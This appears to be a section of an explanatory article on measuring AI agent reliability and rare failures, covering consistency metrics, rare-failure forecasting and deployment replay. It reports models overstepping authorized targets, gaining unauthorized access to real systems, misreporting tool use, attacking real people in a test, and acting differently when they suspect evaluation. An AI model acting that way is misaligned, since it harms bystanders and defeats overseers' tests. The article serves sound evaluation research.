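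*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, which involve handling airline customers' requests. They attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

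Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, and less than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many failed when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

Larger models did better on several measures, including how well their stated confidence matched their results, but they were often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

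Another possible explanation is that the formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails all five attempts. Suppose a small model always completes 30 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 70, so its consistency is 1. A larger model always completes those 30, plus another 30, and has an even chance on the remaining 40. Its accuracy is 80%, but its consistency is only 0.6, even though it is at least as likely as the smaller model to succeed on each task. Its erratic failures are all on tasks that the smaller model never completed, as we would expect from a moving boundary.

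On τ-bench, the newest models committed far fewer violations, such as unauthorized changes and wrong charges, than older models, and the most capable model from each company followed the rules best. However, a language model judged the violations, and the 26 tasks are too few to reveal much about rare but serious violations.

### Do errors become more erratic?

An agent can fail by making the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They split error into two parts:

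error = bias² + variance

Bias is error from a consistent tendency toward the wrong result, and variance is error from differences between attempts. When the right answer is A, a model's error is all bias if it answers B every time, but much of it is variance if its answers scatter among A, B, C and D. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tests included multiple-choice questions and SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software. Errors were more erratic on questions that took more reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions.

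Harder questions also tend to take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had about the same accuracy as the shorter half, but its errors were much more erratic.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

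A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.08 and 0.12. Both parts have fallen, but the share of variance has risen from 40% to 60% because bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at finding the right direction than at following it consistently.

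Erratic errors are easier to fix if the agent can try again. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but it left bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email. Instructing models to reason longer also made most of them slightly less erratic, so reasoning for longer isn't harmful in itself.

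### Failures in teams of agents

People also give long tasks to teams of agents, which could fail in ways that a lone agent cannot. One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists see in groups of people when each member does less because someone else might act.

If agents behaved this way, adding reviewers could cause more problems to be missed. Suppose one agent working alone catches 90% of serious problems. Three agents that check just as carefully and independently would together miss only one in a thousand. But if each agent independently catches only 30% of them because it expects the others to check, together they miss 34%. Making one agent solely responsible for checking would reduce that to 10% without a larger model.

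Bad behavior could also spread if agents copy one another. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat on its own, a network of 256 would have a 23% chance of containing at least one cheater for the others to copy.

Such failures would fit the new-tail reading in that they occur in a setting where people did not use earlier models. But they would come from working with other agents, not necessarily from greater capability. Researchers would have to put weaker models in the same teams to find out whether stronger models are more prone to these failures.

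### Going beyond the authorized target

More capable models don't always misbehave more. OpenAI tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Weaker skills don't explain the change, since Astra also scored higher on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use (72.6% to Sol's 65.7%).

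Even so, a small risk could remain, and longer tasks would offset some of the gain. If each opportunity to overstep carried an independent 1% risk, an agent that met 65 of them would have a 48% chance of overstepping at least once, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the test. Such opportunities are presumably much less common in ordinary work than in the test, but an agent will meet more of them in a week of work than in an hour.

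### Rare inputs or hard tasks?

A three-hour programming job is not a rare request, so failing at one is not obviously a long-tail failure. METR sorts tasks by length and GAIA by difficulty, but neither measures how often similar tasks appeared in training.

Long tasks could still fail because of rare inputs, since a longer task is more likely to contain one. Suppose one step in a thousand is of an unfamiliar kind that an agent always gets wrong. A 100-step task has a 10% chance of containing at least one such step, and a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance. Random slips on 0.1% of ordinary steps would produce the same success rates, so a plot of success against task length would look the same in either case.

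An agent that makes random errors will sometimes succeed when it retries a task, but one that meets a step it can't handle will fail every time unless it finds a way around that step. GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours suggest that both happen, since it always failed on about a third of them and sometimes failed on another third. But the tasks it always failed could be hard for reasons unrelated to rarity. To determine whether rarity is the cause, researchers would have to identify the step where each attempt went wrong and estimate how common that kind of step is in training data.

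Rarity in training seems a more likely cause of failures on tasks that need judgment. Developers improve models at programming and mathematics by training them on huge numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. Such tasks are probably rare in this kind of training, even though they are common in people's work.

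METR's November update included a few long agent tasks that earlier models could not attempt. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

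## Failures too rare to appear in a test

GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in OpenAI's test, but its failure rate could still be above zero. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

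| Clean trials | Highest failure rate consistent with them | Failures per billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

When failures are already too rare to appear in a test, it is hard to confirm that their rate has fallen further. Suppose an old model fails once in a million queries and a new one once in ten million. On a test of 10,000 queries, the old model has a 99% chance of a perfect score and the new one a 99.9% chance, so the test would almost certainly show no difference.

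Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. If the failure rate fell from one in 10 million to one in 20 million, a tester would have to send each model about 230 million queries to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Rates and totals

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in 10 million means 100 failures a day. If a new model halves the rate but traffic triples, failures rise to 150 a day.

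For someone deciding whether to trust a single answer, the failure rate matters more, and the new model is better. The total number of failures matters more if one failure can hurt many people, for example by giving someone working instructions for a weapon.

More traffic also brings in rarer inputs. In the first worked example, the rarest item the largest model could handle came up once in 46 billion requests. That would be about every 46 days at a billion requests a day, and about every 15 days at three billion. Items too rare for the model to handle would also come up three times as often, even though the range of items it could handle had not changed.

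### Predicting the worst query from a small sample

A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how likely each query was to produce a failure, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000, the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%, and an ordinary test would nearly always miss the failure.

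They use the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict the worst one in a much larger set:

1. Draw a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and measure the elicitation probability, p, of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: log(share) = aψ + b.
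4. Extend the line until the share is 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.
5. Convert the score back to a probability.

A straight line in these units means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves each time. The first two rows come from a sample of 1,000 queries and the rest are forecasts:

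| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 32% |

If the tester collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the model would probably never fail. But among a million queries of the same kind, we would expect about one to make the model fail roughly a third of the time.

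The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls along a straight line once the level is high enough.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three patterns elicitation scores follow. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for training, reasoning that searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. They suggest that later work test which pattern fits each case.

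### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used small samples of these queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information.

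The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 240 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. With samples of 1,000 queries, the forecasts' average error fell to a factor of between 16 and 29. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

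These errors are large, but many of the probabilities were tiny. A developer may only need to know whether any query will work reliably. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

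The method also worked fairly well without attackers. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or health advice. They tested whether any would make the model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average.

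No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many queries as its sample, because checking larger ones would take too much compute. Forecasting a day's traffic of a billion queries from a sample of 1,000 means covering a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but its errors grew as the forecasts covered more queries. When they used 1,000 queries to predict the chance of at least one failure in a larger set, the average error rose from about 14-fold for 10,000 queries to 23-fold for 500,000.

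They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the sample. This assumption fails when attackers adjust their requests to the model's replies, or when people start using a more capable model for new kinds of work, such as long agent tasks. The method can therefore predict rarer failures within the sampled distribution, but not failures in a new distribution that nobody has sampled.

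### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get a realistic sample by reusing what people have already asked. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. To test a new model, they cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates in real use.

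The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. They got the direction of change right 84% of the time for kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half. Where Williams and colleagues could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. This fits the earlier finding that known failures are a poor guide to overall rates.

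For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, which engineers could fix.

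They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because the system prompt changed. Comparing two models at a single moment could therefore make an ordinary fluctuation look like progress, even when the failures are common enough to count.

The rule of three also limits what replay can detect among the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%, the same bound that the rule gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million (the chance is about 10%).

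The rate also depends on which conversations researchers count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them, or one in 47,000, among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found only the same four serious cases, or one in 120 million. Neither figure estimates how often this would happen to users, because all four incidents came from tests that one outside partner had set up incorrectly.

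### Making rare failures more common

Another approach is to make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate for the increase. For example, a researcher might steer a model until 10% of its answers show the failure. If the original model is on average one ten-thousandth as likely as the steered model to give those failing answers, its failure rate is about one in 100,000. The estimate will be too low if the steered model doesn't produce every kind of failure that the original does.

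Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods do this in *PosteriorBench*. They collected a billion answers from a small Qwen model, so they knew what its real failures looked like, including some that occurred once in 100,000 answers. No method reproduced the real failures accurately with little computation. Special instructions took little computation and made the failures common, but these failures differed a lot from the real ones. Training the model on real examples came closer, but finding those examples took a huge number of ordinary samples, which researchers want to avoid.

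A third approach treats a tiny probability as the product of larger ones. If 10% of prompts produce fairly bad behavior, 10% of those produce worse behavior, and so on for four steps, the worst behavior has a probability of one in 10,000. A tester who concentrates on the worst cases at each step can estimate that probability with far fewer trials than ordinary sampling.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of extremely long answers this way with as few as 200 trials. But their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and the estimates changed substantially depending on how they generated the strings. They caution against treating the results as rates in real use.

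### When models suspect a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 96% of attempts at one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

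Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it or acting on it, so the 96% does not by itself mean that the measured failure rates are wrong. The effect depends on how the model behaves when it suspects a test. These invented cases assume that it does so in 96% of test cases and never in real use:

| Failure rate when it suspects a test | Failure rate when it doesn't | Rate in the test | Rate in real use |
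|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.14% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.96% | 0.1% |

The last case is possible because a model may take more risks if it thinks nobody can get hurt. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take such behavior seriously even if the model seems to think the setting is simulated.

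Models' suspicion that they are being tested also makes them harder to compare. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognized the tests. In Anthropic's audits, suspicion of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. If suspicion grows with each release, the measured failure rate could fall even if the rate in real use stayed the same.

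Models are less likely to recognize a test when it replays conversations. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned openly about being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

Ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do serious harm. Many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested, however realistic the setting.
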